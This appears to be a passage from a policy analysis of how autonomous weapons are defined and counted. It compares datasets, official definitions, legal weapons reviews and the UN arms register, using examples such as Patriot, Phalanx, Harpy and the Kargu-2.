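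Including systems like Lavender would also make a count much larger. The magazine +972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, though the Israeli army disputes its account. Even a small share of these people would outnumber all the individually documented strikes in which no person chose the target. The total would then mostly measure how armies use databases, so it is better to list these systems separately.

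### What the evidence can show

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. The mode is a software setting, so a fragment of wing or motor is little help in identifying it, and video from the drone's camera may look the same in either mode.

The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia held an unusual amount of evidence. The Molniyas had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. A drone steered through an optical fibre doesn't transmit either, but investigators would probably notice its spool of cable. The Molniyas also carried small Nvidia computers. Ukrainian officials told the newspaper that the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could see the stored terrain images and the types of target it had been trained to recognise.

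This is good evidence that no operator was steering, but weaker evidence of what the software chose, because a list of objects it can recognise doesn't show which one the drone was diving at. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the article. The experts got all their access through Ukraine, which has reasons to stress how reckless the Russian weapon was.

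Makers have commercial reasons to exaggerate. The Kyiv Post reported that the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones advertised a homing module that strikes "Alone. Without you". The module guides a drone toward its target after jamming cuts the link, so a person may well have picked that target. Officials sometimes disagree with each other. Ukraine's ambassador to the EU said that Russia was using AI to let Shahed drones recognise something resembling a power station while offline. According to the Kyiv Post, an unnamed Ukrainian military official called the new feature "more conventional than it appears".

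Armed forces can have the opposite motive, to play down autonomy, because the law of war places its duties on people, and a commander who admits that a machine chose the target invites questions about who verified it. Ukraine's defence ministry writes freely about software that locks on by itself, but in *Smart weapons* it separates the final decision on target selection from the tasks it gives to algorithms. The test near Chasiv Yar, if it happened as described, became public only two years later, when a supplier told a journalist about it.

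## Published counts, and ten weapons counted seven ways

Armed forces rarely disclose which mode a weapon was in when it fired, so nobody has a reliable total of autonomous strikes. Researchers have instead counted types of weapon or the states that own them.

Scharre and Horowitz counted states in 2015. Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, compiled a dataset of weapon types. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, by Roff and Moyes, included it as a spreadsheet for delegates in Geneva. Boulanin and Verbruggen built a larger dataset for SIPRI. Watts and Bode catalogued air defence systems, then loitering munitions in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). Stop Killer Robots described a few examples. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's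 list of AI projects.

| Count | Date | Unit | What gets in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Horowitz | February 2015 | States | Has, or is developing, a supervised defensive weapon | At least 30 |
| Roff | September 2016 | Weapon types | Deployed, with some autonomous capability, five countries | About 250 |
| Boulanin and Verbruggen | April 2017 | Military systems | Any autonomous function, armed or not | 381 |
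| Same dataset | April 2017 | Military systems | Autonomy helps with targeting | 154 |
| Same dataset | April 2017 | Weapon types | Can attack without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
| Same dataset | April 2017 | States | Has automatic air defences | At least 89 |
| Watts and Bode | February 2021 | States | Has operated one of 28 air defence systems | At least 60 |
| Stop Killer Robots | December 2021 | Weapon types | Chosen as examples | 10 |
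| GAO | Early 2021, published 2022 | Projects | Listed by the Pentagon as AI | 685 |
| *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* | April 2023 | Weapon types | Sample of loitering munitions, however autonomous | 24 |

The weapon researchers mostly worked from public material such as brochures, official fact sheets and press reports. Boulanin and Verbruggen looked for at least three independent sources for each system, though they often struggled to find that many, and graded how reliable the information was.

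### Thirty states, then 89, then 60

The published counts of states rise from at least 30 in 2015 to 89 in 2017, then fall to 60 in 2021. Nothing suggests that some thirty states got rid of their air defences between 2017 and 2021.

Scharre and Horowitz published an appendix of 16 "selected examples", six for air defence and ten for protecting vehicles, with the operators of each. They counted states that "employ or have in development" at least one such system. South Africa seems to qualify only because it was producing LEDS-150, a system for shooting down rockets aimed at vehicles, which had no operators yet. The appendix leaves out some common weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen give 35 users for one of them, the Swiss-made Skyguard gun system, more than Scharre and Horowitz found for the entire category.

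The figure of 89 may be too high. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe these states in their text as having "automatic" air defences, but their map caption says "automatic" or "semi-automatic". If the map shows the same 89 states, some may own only systems that need a person to approve each shot. The oldest model they found still in use was the Soviet S-75, introduced in 1957.

Watts and Bode's figure of 60 covers states that have operated at least one of their 28 systems, including any that have since retired them. Their count is smaller probably because they chose a narrower range of systems. All three counts are stated as minimums.

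The first figure also stayed in use too long. More than eight years after the 2015 paper, Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* stated that "today, at least 30 countries operate" such systems. By then, the rule no longer included "have in development". The sentence is true, since 89 is more than 30, but a reader would reasonably take it for a current estimate.

### From 381 systems to about 30

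Roff told HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons* that she built her dataset because people in the debate kept bringing up the same few weapons. She wanted a broad list to show that autonomy "isn't just binary". She recorded about 20 variables for each system, including whether it could navigate, acquire targets and recognise them automatically. The dataset covered Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, but not Israel, which makes Harpy, or Britain, which makes Brimstone.

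A broad list easily becomes a claim about autonomous weapons. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reported on Roff's study and used the homing missile as an example, but American policy classes most homing missiles as semi-autonomous. The headline is defensible under other definitions, but we can't tell from the figure of 250 how many of the weapons can choose a target.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset is easier to take apart. Of the 381 systems, 195 are unarmed, 175 are weapons, and 11 could be either. Autonomy helps with some part of targeting in 154 of them:

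- In 50, the software suggests targets and a person decides whether to attack.
- In 31, the researchers could not tell whether the system also attacks by itself.
- 24 are surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed.
- 49 can attack without a person's direct involvement.

The 49 systems in the report's appendix are the closest thing to a published count of autonomous weapon types. They comprise 19 air defence systems, 17 systems for protecting vehicles, three sentry guns, nine loitering weapons and Taranis, an experimental British aircraft. Not all were in service. Five of the loitering weapons had been cancelled, ten of the vehicle systems were not in use, two of the air defence systems had no users and one sentry gun had been retired. Removing these and Taranis leaves about 30.

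Some of the remaining 30 are also debatable. The appendix lists Israel's Sentry Tech gun as capable of autonomous engagement, but the main text says that it only alerts an operator, who then takes control. If the main text is right, Sentry Tech doesn't belong on the list.

Aegis is missing from the appendix, although the main text discusses its fully automatic mode. The Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship's gun much like Phalanx, is also missing, probably because the Netherlands was not among the 12 countries the researchers covered. They didn't cover Turkey either, so the dataset would have missed a weapon like the Kargu-2 even if that weapon had been on sale.

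In the largest omission, Boulanin and Verbruggen deliberately left guided munitions out of their count and gave a "non-representative" sample of 18 instead. They recorded that crews could assign five of these a type of target rather than a specific one. Two of the five are encapsulated torpedo mines, which wait underwater and release a torpedo when a ship passes. Scharre and Horowitz thought these mines were "de facto" selecting their own targets. They counted the Russian-made PMK-2, which Boulanin and Verbruggen's count excludes, alongside Harpy as a rare example of a fully autonomous weapon in service.

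The count of loitering weapons rose for several reasons. Scharre and Horowitz found one operational loitering weapon in 2015, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found four in 2017. Two of the three additions, Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, were new in 2016. The third, Harop, dates from 2005. Scharre and Horowitz may have left it out because a person usually picks its targets, or because they didn't know it had an autonomous mode. If one counts Harop in both years, the real increase was from two to four.

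Introduction dates also differ between sources. Scharre and Horowitz give 2002 for Patriot, presumably because they had a later version in mind, while Boulanin and Verbruggen give 1984. A timeline using the 2002 date would show Patriot entering service 11 years after crews used its automatic mode in the Gulf War.

The catalogue of loitering munitions avoids some of these problems by covering one kind of weapon and recording how autonomous each model appears to be. Its 24 entries still can't be read as a count of autonomous weapons, because its compilers warn that a munition may have a "latent" capability that no armed force has fielded, and that they don't know the rules under which soldiers use it.

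Stop Killer Robots chose its ten weapons to illustrate trends, including the growing number of companies and countries that make weapons with some autonomy. Automated Decision Research (the campaign's monitoring team) and a separate project called Autonomous Weapons Watch also publish lists online. These lists are useful for finding out about particular weapons, but their length is a poor measure of how many autonomous weapons exist, because an additional entry may mean only that somebody has written up another example.

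### The Pentagon's list of AI projects

In 2022 the GAO reported that the Pentagon's inventory contained 685 AI projects as of early 2021, some connected with major weapons. The inventory left out classified projects, so the true number was higher.

This list included projects that involved AI, whether or not they had anything to do with choosing targets. Software that predicts when a lorry will need repairs could qualify. There would have been little reason to include Phalanx, although the definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2018 arguably covers it. One weapon could also correspond to several projects or to none.

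The GAO's figure is 14 times Boulanin and Verbruggen's 49, and the two came out about four years apart. They count different things, so the difference is not evidence of explosive growth in autonomous weapons. Some of the clearest cases in the smaller list, such as the Israeli Harpy, could never have appeared in an inventory of the Pentagon's own projects.

### Ten weapons and seven tests

The published counts differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the definition. That effect is easier to see when the list of weapons stays fixed and only the definition changes. The table below does this for ten weapons, most of which appear in earlier sections. Each row specifies how a crew uses the weapon, because under several of the definitions, whether the weapon counts depends on how it is used.

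Five of the tests are official definitions: the American one from 2023, the ICRC's, Britain's former one, China's five characteristics from 2018 and the UN working characterization from 2026. The sixth adds China's proposed lethality requirement to the UN text, so a weapon must also be "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The seventh requires only that the weapon use machine learning to find or follow its target.

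| Weapon and use | US | ICRC | Former British | Chinese | UN 2026 | UN, designed to kill people | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren torpedo (1943), at a ship the captain has seen | No | Arguable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
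| AMRAAM, at one chosen aircraft | No | Arguable | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brimstone, searching an area | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile, sent after one distant ship | Arguable | Yes | No | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Harpy, over a patrol area | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Kargu-2, as used in Libya | Arguable | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes |
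| Drone with terminal guidance, at a target the pilot marked | No | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable |
| **Total** | **5 to 7** | **6 to 9** | **0** | **0** | **5 to 7** | **0 to 1** | **1 to 2** |

The lower number in each total leaves out the arguable cases and the higher one includes them.

Nine of the 70 cells are arguable, and four of these are for the Kargu-2, because nobody has established whether the drones in Libya chose their own targets. If STM is right that an operator has to press a button, all four become "no". The Kargu-2's "yes" for machine learning is based on STM's advertising.

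The Tomahawk's classification is arguable because the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage. The crew intended to hit one ship, but the missile would attack any ship it found. The missile is easier to classify under the ICRC's definition, since nobody could know which ship it would hit.

The Wren and AMRAAM are uncertain only in the ICRC column. They qualify on a strict reading, because the user doesn't know the exact time and place of the strike, but not on a more natural one, because the captain and the pilot know which ship or aircraft is supposed to be hit.

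Brimstone's "yes" in the American column depends on the Pentagon's 2023 definition of a "specific target group". Under the 2012 directive, that entry would have been arguable and the American total would have been 4 to 7.

### Why the totals differ so much

The largest gap is between the ICRC's definition, which covers at least six of the ten weapons, and the former British and Chinese definitions, which cover none. The British definition required a weapon to understand what its commander wanted, and none of the ten can. Britain repeated this definition in doctrine published in August 2017, a few months after Boulanin and Verbruggen closed their dataset of 49 weapon types. That year, a British official could have counted zero autonomous weapons and a SIPRI researcher 49, even if they agreed about what each weapon could do.

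Such high thresholds are still in use. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves "genuine" autonomy for systems that take a goal and work out how to achieve it, including the route, the target and the method of attack. By that standard, it finds that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. It treats the automatic target recognition used in Ukraine as a narrower function, but some drones with that function might be counted under the ICRC's definition.

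China's definition also counts none of the ten weapons, but for a different reason. Its first three characteristics are lethality, no human control during the task, and no way to stop the weapon. If the task begins at launch, these describe the 1943 Wren torpedo, the Tomahawk and the Harpy fairly well, but they exclude Phalanx, a computerised gun from 1980, because a sailor can switch it off. All ten weapons fail the last condition, that the weapon should learn and expand its abilities in unexpected ways. A weapon with a trained neural network would usually fail it too, because its makers normally stop training the network before they deliver it.

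The gap between the ICRC's total and the machine-learning total is smaller, but the two lists hardly overlap. None of the six clear cases in the ICRC column has a "yes" for machine learning, and the Kargu-2 is the only weapon that could be on both lists. This is partly because the first eight weapons in the table had all entered service by 2017, when machine learning in weapons was still experimental. Manufacturers may since have put trained models into newer versions of Brimstone or Patriot without saying so, in which case the total in the last column is too low.

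The drone with terminal guidance shows the same split in reverse. It is the most recent of the ten and the one whose makers are most likely to advertise AI, yet it has no "yes" in any column. Only the machine learning answer could be "yes", because the tracker may or may not be a trained model. The American, ICRC and UN answers are "no" because a pilot marks the target, and all three change to "yes" if the software marks it instead.

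The lethality requirement has the largest effect for its length. It reduces the UN total from between five and seven to at most one, because only the Kargu-2 might still count.

The American and UN columns agree in every row, since both now exempt a weapon when people have picked a specific target or group.

None of the published lists exactly matches a column. Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI list of 49 systems includes only three of the ten weapons, Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy. Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 paper counts those three as autonomous, along with Aegis and the Tomahawk. Brimstone clearly meets the American definition when it searches an area, but it is on neither list because Boulanin and Verbruggen excluded guided munitions and Scharre and Horowitz don't mention it.

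### How much the choice of weapons and uses matters

The totals are not estimates of how common autonomous weapons are, because these ten are not a random sample. Three of them are air defence systems, so if governments used the open clause in the UN text to exclude air defences, the UN total would fall from between five and seven to between two and four. Adding more homing missiles to the table would widen the gap between the American and ICRC columns, because the two definitions differ most on those weapons.

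The way crews use the weapons matters even more. If they leave as little as possible to the software, the UN total is zero, or one if the Tomahawk counts. In that case, a sailor picks a speedboat for Phalanx to shoot at, operators choose each target for Aegis, Patriot and the Kargu-2, a soldier holds a laser on Brimstone's target, and Harpy attacks one radar that the crew has already located. Crews use the other weapons as in the table.

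Now suppose that crews leave as much as possible to the software. The captain fires the Wren hoping that a ship will come along, the pilot launches AMRAAM at empty sky, the Tomahawk's crew has no particular ship in mind, the Kargu-2 attacks whatever it recognises, and the small drone dives at the first lorry it finds. The air defence systems, Brimstone and Harpy work as in the table. All ten are then in the category, although the weapons and the definition have not changed.

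## Whether shifting definitions let gradual autonomy escape scrutiny

If crews can move ten weapons into or out of the category without altering any of them, a weapon might also become steadily more autonomous while its label stays the same and nobody looks at it again. The argument that this happens has four steps:

1. Once a weapon is familiar, people stop calling it autonomous.
2. Officials, lawyers and campaigners examine the weapons that carry the label.
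3. Autonomy grows in steps too small to earn the label back.
4. So a weapon can become highly autonomous without anybody reviewing it.

The conclusion is only that shifting definitions can let gradual increases in autonomy escape scrutiny, so one well-documented case would establish it, though it would matter much more if it happened often. The answer also depends heavily on what "reviewing" means, because a weapon can get no press coverage and still be reviewed by a military lawyer, or get coverage without legal review.

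### Whether familiar weapons lose the label

DARPA listed cruise missiles as autonomous in 1983, and American policy now calls many such missiles semi-autonomous, which fits the first step. The change went the other way for ships' guns. The US Navy described Phalanx as "automatic" for years before its fact file used the word "autonomously". People have also applied the term "AI" to older weapons in retrospect. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Vice Admiral Jon Hill, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, as saying in 2019 of American weapons from 15 to 20 years earlier that "you see artificial intelligence there".

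Familiar weapons do seem to stop worrying people. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published answers to common questions about the treaty it wanted. The treaty would have regulated every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, including Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. But the campaign thought these two "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they shoot at munitions and not at people, and a person can override them. The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to describe the human involvement a treaty should require.

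So the first step is wrong for these guns, but a weaker version is right. A familiar weapon may keep the label, or even gain it, and still stop attracting criticism.

### Bode and Watts on air defence

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts base their argument on this weaker version. They define a norm as a shared understanding of what behaviour is appropriate. Governments can set norms by negotiating a text, but norms can also develop from what armed forces do every day. In Bode and Watts's view, decades of operating automatic air defences have made it seem normal for a person to watch a screen while the computer picks the targets. No parliament or conference debated this. They fear that if a treaty ever requires meaningful human control, governments will take it to mean whatever their air defence crews already do. An article on E-International Relations makes a similar argument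 about remote warfare generally, but focuses less on the novelty of autonomy than on how practices that weaken human control become accepted.

Their evidence comes from a catalogue of 28 systems and from five shootings.

In the catalogue, the reported time from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode is about six seconds for five short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. For the longer-range S-400 it is nine or ten seconds. Bode and Watts use the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control, which distinguishes a computer that waits for approval from one that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot in time. They argue that the two differ little in practice when the crew has only a few seconds to decide.

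The shootings are the Vincennes case, the two Patriot accidents of 2003, and the downing of two airliners, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in 2020. The Patriot accidents are the most informative. Between the two wars with Iraq, the US Army became so confident in Patriot's automatic mode that it cut crew training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. The system for telling friend from foe had performed badly in exercises, and Army specialists knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The crew that shot down the British Tornado didn't know about these weaknesses and had about a minute to decide.

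The best support for the thesis is an American law that since 1987 has barred missile defences from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined an affirmative human decision, and Hawley says the law has barely affected how the Army develops and operates such weapons. Having somebody at the console was enough to comply. Practice settled what the words meant while the text stayed the same, which is the process that Bode and Watts describe.

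The thesis combines several claims that are not equally well supported. Crews do seem to have little real control in the fastest engagements, but it is less clear that control has eroded for ships' guns. Phalanx had its automatic mode when it entered service in 1980, and its crew is short of time mainly because missiles are fast. Crews of these guns therefore had little control from the beginning, at least compared with the gunners of the Second World War. Patriot is a better example of erosion, since the Army first advised against the automatic mode, then relied on it, then cut the training.

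The weakest claim is that practice shapes what diplomats will accept. Bode and Watts infer acceptance largely from states continuing to buy and upgrade these systems after the accidents. But a government can accept a degree of autonomy against missiles heading toward a ship and reject it for drones over a city. The American directive makes roughly this distinction by exempting crew-supervised defences from senior review. Better evidence would be a delegate in Geneva, or an official in a procurement file, citing Phalanx as the model for how much control a newer weapon needs. The campaign's answer about Phalanx and Iron Dome comes close, which is a little surprising because the campaign opposes autonomous weapons.

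Bode and Watts admit that their public sources have gaps, and they chose some systems for the catalogue because those systems had shot down airliners. Engagements that went well leave fewer documents, so a study of failures can't show how often supervision works.

### Upgrades that keep the name

The third step requires cases where a weapon gained autonomy but kept its name and category. There are fewer public examples than one might expect.

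Patriot is the clearest of the older examples. In the late 1980s, a software update let it track and intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. It already had an automatic mode, but ballistic missiles move too fast for step-by-step approval, which made that mode hard to do without. Because the system was still called Patriot and still classed as air defence, a list of weapon types would have shown no change during those years.

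Goalkeeper, the ship's gun, is a weaker case. A Dutch naval website reported in 2016 that an upgraded version could detect and switch targets faster and time its shots better, "partly due to new algorithms". Bode and Watts treat this as a sign of AI, but a new algorithm can be ordinary programming, and the report doesn't mention any new kind of target.

A Russian gun changed more. The older AK-630M, like Phalanx, protects ships at close range, but Russia's arms export agency advertises the upgraded AK-630M-2 for use against "enemy manpower and firing points on the shore". Adding people on land to the targets of a gun designed for missiles is a large step. The advertisement, as Bode and Watts quote it, doesn't specify who picks those people, and a gunner may well do so.

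The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone, kept its name when it gained machine-vision tracking. It is the best recent example of an upgrade that adds target recognition, but it is evidence both for and against the third step. Headline writers soon called it fully autonomous after the Zaporizhzhia strike, and the Kargu-2 had received the same label on much weaker evidence.

Upgrades can also give people more control, as Brimstone's laser seeker and Harop's camera did.

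Even so, many people in the field expect gradual change. Stop Killer Robots predicted in 2021 that there would be "continued steps towards more autonomy" and no single turning point. The Russian agency behind Marker, an experimental ground robot, described the development of combat robots as "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator". Removing the operator completely may not require new software. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, soldiers usually approve the strikes of loitering munitions that recognise targets with AI, but some of these weapons appear able to attack without that approval.

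### The law of war and Article 36 reviews

The most obvious objection is to the second step, since the law of war does not depend on whether a weapon is called autonomous. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians whether she uses a rifle, a Phalanx gun or a swarm of drones. This is a good objection to the view that relabelling a weapon changes what an army may do with it.

A legal duty doesn't make anyone examine the weapon. Commanders can only take proper care if they know what the software does. The Patriot crew in 2003 had the same duties as everyone else but didn't know that the system's computer tended to misclassify aircraft.

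Legal reviews are supposed to fill this gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention autonomy or AI. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that Article 36 covers even Lavender, which doesn't fire weapons, because it helps choose targets.

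Most lawyers read the duty to review new weapons as also covering modified ones. Buchan considers an existing weapon "new" after a material change. Making a drone smaller to save fuel would not need a review, but turning defensive software into software that pursues an attacker would. Britain goes further and says it will review a system again after any change in its use or capability. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that the review must include a targeting sensor installed in a missile. Under any of these standards, an upgrade that lets a drone recognise lorries should trigger a review, whatever the drone is called.

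The larger problem is that few states are known to review their weapons. In 2006 only nine had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a review procedure. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, found at least twenty, and other estimates she cites range from 15 to 20. Buchan still relies on a 2019 figure of fewer than 20. Jevglevskaja's twenty include the United States and Israel, which had not joined the protocol, so her list includes only 18 of its 174 parties, about one in ten. Some of those, such as Russia, are listed because they told other governments that they comply.

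Counting states makes the coverage look worse than it is, because the twenty include most of the countries that designed the weapons discussed so far. Important gaps remain, however. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, and Azerbaijan, which has used Harop, had not joined the protocol either. China had joined but was among the states that doubted the value of reviews for autonomous weapons.

Outsiders can seldom check the quality of the reviews, because states usually classify them. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) had to rely on the authorities' answers to a questionnaire for their survey of nine countries in the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*. SIPRI (2015) had warned that testing weapons with autonomous features takes a lot of money and technical skill, which some states lack. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* adds that states may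 have to adapt their usual review procedure to AI.

A test based on "material change" can also miss small steps that add up. Suppose a loitering munition gets ten software updates, each of which lets it search an area 20 percent larger, and lawyers review only changes of 25 percent or more. None of the updates would be reviewed, but after all ten the weapon would search about six times the original area. If the lawyers instead compared each update with the last version they had approved, they would review the second, when the area had grown by 44 percent. Buchan rejects continuous review of AI weapons, while Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons to their whole service life. The group Article 36 (2016) suggested automatic follow-up reviews, new reviews when evidence of harm appears, and publishing some of the results.

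Legal reviews also can't answer Bode and Watts's argument, because reviewers assess whether the law would prohibit the weapon. A weapon may still be lawful when its crew's control has shrunk to a few seconds' veto, and an honest reviewer would then say so.

### American rules on modified weapons

The United States has handled gradual increases in autonomy better than most countries. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an existing weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification needs the same senior approval as a new one. An approved autonomous weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially from what officials approved. Because changes are measured against the approved version, a series of small ones should trigger a review once their combined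 effect is substantial. Lawfare cited the explicit treatment of existing systems as one of the 2023 improvements.

Exempt weapons have no approved version to compare a modified one with. If engineers changed how Phalanx chooses among incoming missiles, the gun would remain exempt and the senior officials would not review the change. The directive still requires testing and a legal review of modifications to an exempt weapon, and officials must document why it is exempt. Commanders also may not modify or use it outside the exemption without approval. For example, an American gun that began firing automatically at people ashore would lose the exemption, which covers only attacks on equipment.

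The rules look sound as written, but the Pentagon seems to have rarely used the senior review. In 2019, about seven years after the directive was issued, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet suggested that either no programme had combined the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received waivers. Human Rights Watch cites the same statement, along with a Congressional Research Service report from that year that identified no reviewed weapon.

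Developers may have avoided weapons that would need senior approval, which would mean the directive worked. But the senior review is also the check that most clearly depends on how a weapon is labeled. LRASM did not go through it because the Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous. The second step of the argument therefore holds for this review but not for the law of war or Article 36.

### More attention for new weapons, and less for old ones

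A new label can also help critics by drawing scrutiny to a weapon. As the terms "loitering munition" and "autonomous weapon" caught on, the Harpy and similar weapons attracted think-tank papers, campaign reports and a catalogue of 24 models.

However, this attention is not a review, and it depends on how weapons are categorised. Someone compiling a catalogue may not recognise a quadcopter with a separately bought homing module as a loitering munition. Researchers also have to rely on what manufacturers publish. Bode and Watts complained in 2021 that the debate concentrated on emerging technologies and neglected air defences already in service. That is still partly true of the Geneva talks, where China argued in 2026 for leaving out weapons that have existed for a long time.

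A reasonable argument for China's position is that old weapons may deserve less scrutiny because people understand them better. Manufacturers have built more than 850 Phalanx guns, and crews have used them for over forty years with few known accidents. Researchers and officials have limited time, and it makes sense to spend more of it on a new drone that recognises people.

The argument is good for Phalanx but bad for Patriot. The Army had used Patriot for almost two decades by 2003, and some specialists understood its faults quite well, but the crews who had to act on that knowledge didn't have it. Familiarity made things worse, since the Army's confidence in the system led it to cut training. A weapon's age is also a poor guide to how well people understand it once its software has changed. By one estimate, Patriot's air battle functions ran on more than 3.5 million lines of code, and it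 is hard to believe that anyone understood all of it just because the launchers were old. It would be more sensible to ask how much the software, the targets and the crew's job have changed since somebody last examined them.

Bode and Watts propose conditions that apply whatever a weapon is called and however old it is. Its operators should understand how it chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the computer's choice and stop the attack. Few crews with six seconds to act could meet these conditions, so applying them strictly would rule out automatic defences that save sailors' lives. This is a serious drawback that Bode and Watts don't fully address, though they accept that even rigorous training has limits.

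### Deliberate narrowing and unplanned change

A definition can narrow because a government wants to keep a weapon out of the debate, or because usage changes without anyone planning it. Both may affect a count in the same way, but they need different remedies. Bode and Watts suspect that the narrowing is deliberate in some cases. They write that governments may call a weapon "highly automated" to suggest more human control, or add demanding conditions to a definition to shield systems under development.

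Having a motive doesn't show that a government acted on it. Several kinds of evidence could help to tell the two apart.

| Evidence | If a government narrowed the term on purpose | If usage changed by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The wording changes shortly before a decision that depends on it | The wording changes slowly, with no such decision nearby |
| Direction | The change removes weapons the government owns or wants | The change adds some of its weapons and removes others |
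| Audience | Officials use a narrower word with diplomats than with buyers | They use the same words with both |
| Reaction to criticism | They keep the wording after critics explain the problem | They correct it or seem puzzled |
| Drafts | Officials checked which weapons each version would cover | Nobody checked |

The Navy's shift toward calling Phalanx "autonomous" looks unplanned, since anyone trying to hide the weapon's autonomy would avoid that word. Popular usage probably drifts without a plan too. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* argues that the term is vague and that people fill the gaps with imagination. Someone who imagines a walking robot will not think of a gun turret, even if no ministry tries to influence them.

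The narrowing of definitions at the Geneva talks is plainly deliberate. When delegates proposed phrases, others objected that the wording would cover their own missiles. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, told a British parliamentary committee that some states' insistence on particular definitions had often frustrated progress there. But much of this happened in recorded meetings where opponents could answer, so it is hard to call it an escape from scrutiny. The manufacturers' case is less clear. A witness quoted by a House of Lords committee said that defence companies "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products in marketing" and play it down before international bodies. The conflicting statements from the Kargu-2's maker may be an example.

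Britain is the hardest case. Its Ministry of Defence published its demanding definition in 2011, before the Geneva talks began and before campaigners had organised, so officials can hardly have written it to frustrate either. By the time the ministry repeated the definition in 2017, it was funding research that could support armed autonomous drones, and the group Article 36 had published a critique of its position. In 2014, Lord Astor told the House of Lords on the ministry's behalf that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". In automatic mode nobody approves the individual shots, so his answer is accurate only if switching the gun on counts as authorising them, or if British crews don't use that mode.

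This pattern could reflect deliberate narrowing, or a ministry that copied a paragraph from an old document and defended it out of habit. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, later urged Britain to align its definition with those of partners such as the United States, and to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already in wide use. The government's refusal to adopt any definition makes habit a less convincing explanation. The drafts of the 2017 document would be better evidence than anything now public, because they might show whether officials checked the wording against Phalanx or the Taranis drone before approving it, and so knew what they were leaving out.

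## Registers of autonomous weapons

If a ministry had to list its weapons in public, people could find out which ones its definition of autonomous weapons left out without needing its old drafts. Governments already report tanks, warships and missiles to the public UN Register of Conventional Arms, which includes some of the disputed weapons.

### How the UN Register works

The UN General Assembly set up the Register in 1991 to help governments notice dangerous build-ups of arms. Each year UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, asks member states what they exported and imported in the previous calendar year in seven categories of major weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. States also report small arms on a separate form. Reports on 2025 were due by 31 May 2026, according to UNODA's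 *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), and a state that traded nothing should send a "nil" report.

Reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary, and the UN requests data only on trade. It invites states to add their holdings and what they buy from domestic factories. United Nations (2016), an expert review of the Register, found that an average of ten states a year gave figures for domestic production between 2012 and 2015. Russia therefore need not report a Molniya drone that it builds and fires at Zaporizhzhia.

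UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90 percent of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. But although 175 states have reported at least once, the UN received only 113 reports in 2007, 54 in 2015 and 65 in 2024. ATT (2026), a set of slides on the Arms Trade Treaty, gives "68 + 4" reports on 2025 transfers as of 23 August, which probably means between 68 and 72, or a little over a third of UN members.

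Most of the fall in reports between 2007 and 2015 came from states with nothing to declare. Nil reports dropped from about 60 to about 14, which accounts for roughly 46 of the 59 missing reports. Support for the Register held up much better than reporting. Of the 163 states that voted for it in 2011 or 2013, 69 sent no report from 2011 to 2015.

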